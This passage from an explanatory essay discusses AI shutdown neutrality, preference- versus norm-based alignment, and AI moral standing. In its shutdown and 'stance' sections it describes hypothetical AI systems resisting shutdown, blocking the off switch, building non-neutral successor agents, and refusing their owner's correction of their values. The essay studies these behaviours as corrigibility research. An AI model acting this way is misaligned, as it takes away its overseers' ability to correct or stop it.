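To train such an agent, developers let it play the same game many times and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same length. Suppose each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9. The agent would then earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for choosing the same length twice, and 2 for choosing each length once. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random.

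In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way in small grid worlds, where an agent could extend the game by moving onto a button. They measured how evenly each agent chose between the available game lengths and how well it performed. They concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. Thornley and his colleagues had reached the same conclusion after earlier tests on simpler agents.

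However, Cullen and colleagues measured performance relative to the length of the game. Suppose a short game contains 1 coin and a long one 3. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every coin gets a perfect score, but it averages 2 coins when it could have had 3. A high score therefore doesn't show that the agent gets as much done as an ordinary one, though collecting fewer coins is no fault if the aim is for the agent not to extend its own life. Results from small grid worlds are also weak evidence about agents that can deceive people or copy themselves.

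Neutrality also gives no verdict if resisting shutdown looks better when the agent stops at one time and worse when it stops at another. For example, an agent might treat surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make 10 paperclips, instead of 2, if it resists and stops late. Resisting would then look better if it stops late, but allowing shutdown would still look better if it stops early. Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble, because an agent looking for evidence of its power would learn more by surviving with hardly any effort, and such weak resistance would probably fail.

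The agent might also block shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the off switch. Several switches would help. It might also build other agents that are not neutral, though Thornley points out that exact copies would be neutral. A designer would also have to decide whether an accidental breakdown counts as shutdown. If it does, a neutral agent won't give up anything to make breakdowns less likely.

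Thornley proposes the design as a backup in case developers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably unwilling to resist shutdown. It should work even if the agent cares only about paperclips, but it would not stop the agent from doing harm while it is running.

### Preferences or norms?

Thornley's proposal deals with when an agent should stop. What it should do in the meantime is a separate matter, and the usual answer is that it should satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify four theses behind this answer and reject all of them:

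- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

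The first thesis allows for mistakes. In a common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If the coast has a utility of 1 and home has 0, someone with β = 1 chooses the coast 73% of the time, and someone with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. But human mistakes are often systematic. If a brochure's wording always makes the coast sound better than it is, this model will treat the effect of the wording as part of what the reader wants. Adding a list of known biases to the model would correct only for the biases on the list, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means a machine can't learn the biases and the preferences together from behaviour alone.

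The deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Ana preferred the coast this year because her sister would be there. A machine that recorded only her choice, and not her reason, would book the coast again next year even if her sister were somewhere else. The gap between a utility function and a preference is therefore a practical problem when engineers model people, too. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale, as sailing and hiking were for Maya.

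Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the second thesis partly because rational agents need not maximise expected utility and partly because expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. The third thesis is unclear when a person's preferences change or conflict from one setting to another. The fourth requires adding up different people's preferences, although their utilities have no common scale, and it may give people a reason to misreport what they want.

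Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A program that prepares tax returns, for example, should follow the standards of a good accountant even if its client would prefer to hide some income. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They imagine many systems with different purposes and norms, instead of one powerful system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

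There is still a case for aligning AI with preferences. A good assistant has to know what the user wants, so the norms of its role will often depend on her preferences. People who negotiate norms also have preferences about the result, and those with more power may get their way. And if developers can override what a user wants because they think they have a better idea of a good life, she may reasonably prefer a machine that just does as she asks.

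Because objectives are hard to specify, Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about them. A machine that doesn't know whether people value the vase on the table has a reason to avoid knocking it over. This approach doesn't treat any list of preferences as complete, but the machine still needs a way to learn what people value and to judge when it has learned enough.

The two sides may be closer than they look, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic but not to using them as evidence. An assistant could normally follow its user's preferences because its role requires this, and stop when following them would harm someone else. Deciding who writes such exceptions would be harder. An assistant could also follow these norms reliably without endorsing them.

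### Would a stance make a system safer?

An assistant that endorsed its norms may seem more trustworthy than one that merely followed them. A paperclip maximiser without a stance never considers whether paperclips are worth making, whereas a machine that evaluated its own goals might drop one it found foolish or refuse a cruel order.

But a machine that can refuse a cruel order may also refuse correction. Suppose the factory controller values human life and rejects an instruction to vent poisonous gas into the street. The owner later finds it so cautious about accidents that it won't let anyone repair the presses, and she tries to adjust its values. If the controller is convinced its values are right, it may resist her for much the same reason it refused to release the gas. Reflection could also make it abandon a good goal, since a machine that reconsiders its aims won't necessarily move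 closer to human ones.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks a machine that really cared about anything would be harder to command. He belongs to a school that traces the mind to the way living things keep themselves alive. A cell, for example, must let nutrients in without falling apart, so some things are good or bad for it. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade if it doesn't practise them, but which overheats if it practises too much. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. He told Quanta Magazine that such a system "would care more fundamentally about existing" than about completing anyone else's goals.

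If Di Paolo is right, giving a machine a stance would also give it the drive to survive that LeCun and Zador were glad machines lacked. This seems likely for his robot, but it is less clear that it holds for everything that could have preferences. Romeo cared more about Juliet than about staying alive. Hausman describes a preference as a comparison that takes everything relevant into account, and this doesn't require a body in danger of breaking down.

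A stance might even favour correction. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a "corrigibly aligned" model, which values whatever people value and so wants to find out what that is. The essay compares it to a devout Christian who wants to value what God values and so studies his teachings. Such a model would have a reason to welcome its owner's corrections, because it could learn her values from them. It might still resist if it became convinced that it understood her values better than she did.

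Whether a stance makes a system safer therefore depends on what the system endorses, especially its attitude to being changed. A system can accept correction without a stance, since the controller that counted only today's paperclips let its owner replace its function.

### Moral standing

A machine's stance may matter more to how people should treat it than to how dangerous it is. MIRI makes a similar point about consciousness by comparing an AI to a bear. We can predict a bear's behaviour without knowing whether it is conscious, but the answer might affect how we ought to treat it. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to extend it to any physical object. He asks how likely a roughly rational designer would be to choose the object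 in order to maximise a given utility function, and gives simpler functions more weight. The object's welfare is then the average of the values that the possible functions assign to the world, weighted by the functions' probabilities. A stone should turn out to have a function that gives every outcome the same value, so nothing that happens matters to it. But a machine that reliably makes paperclips would probably have some interest in more paperclips existing, and shutting it down might set back that interest. If a preference requires pleasure or some other evaluation, however, reliable pursuit alone gives us no reason to count the machine's goal among the interests we should weigh.
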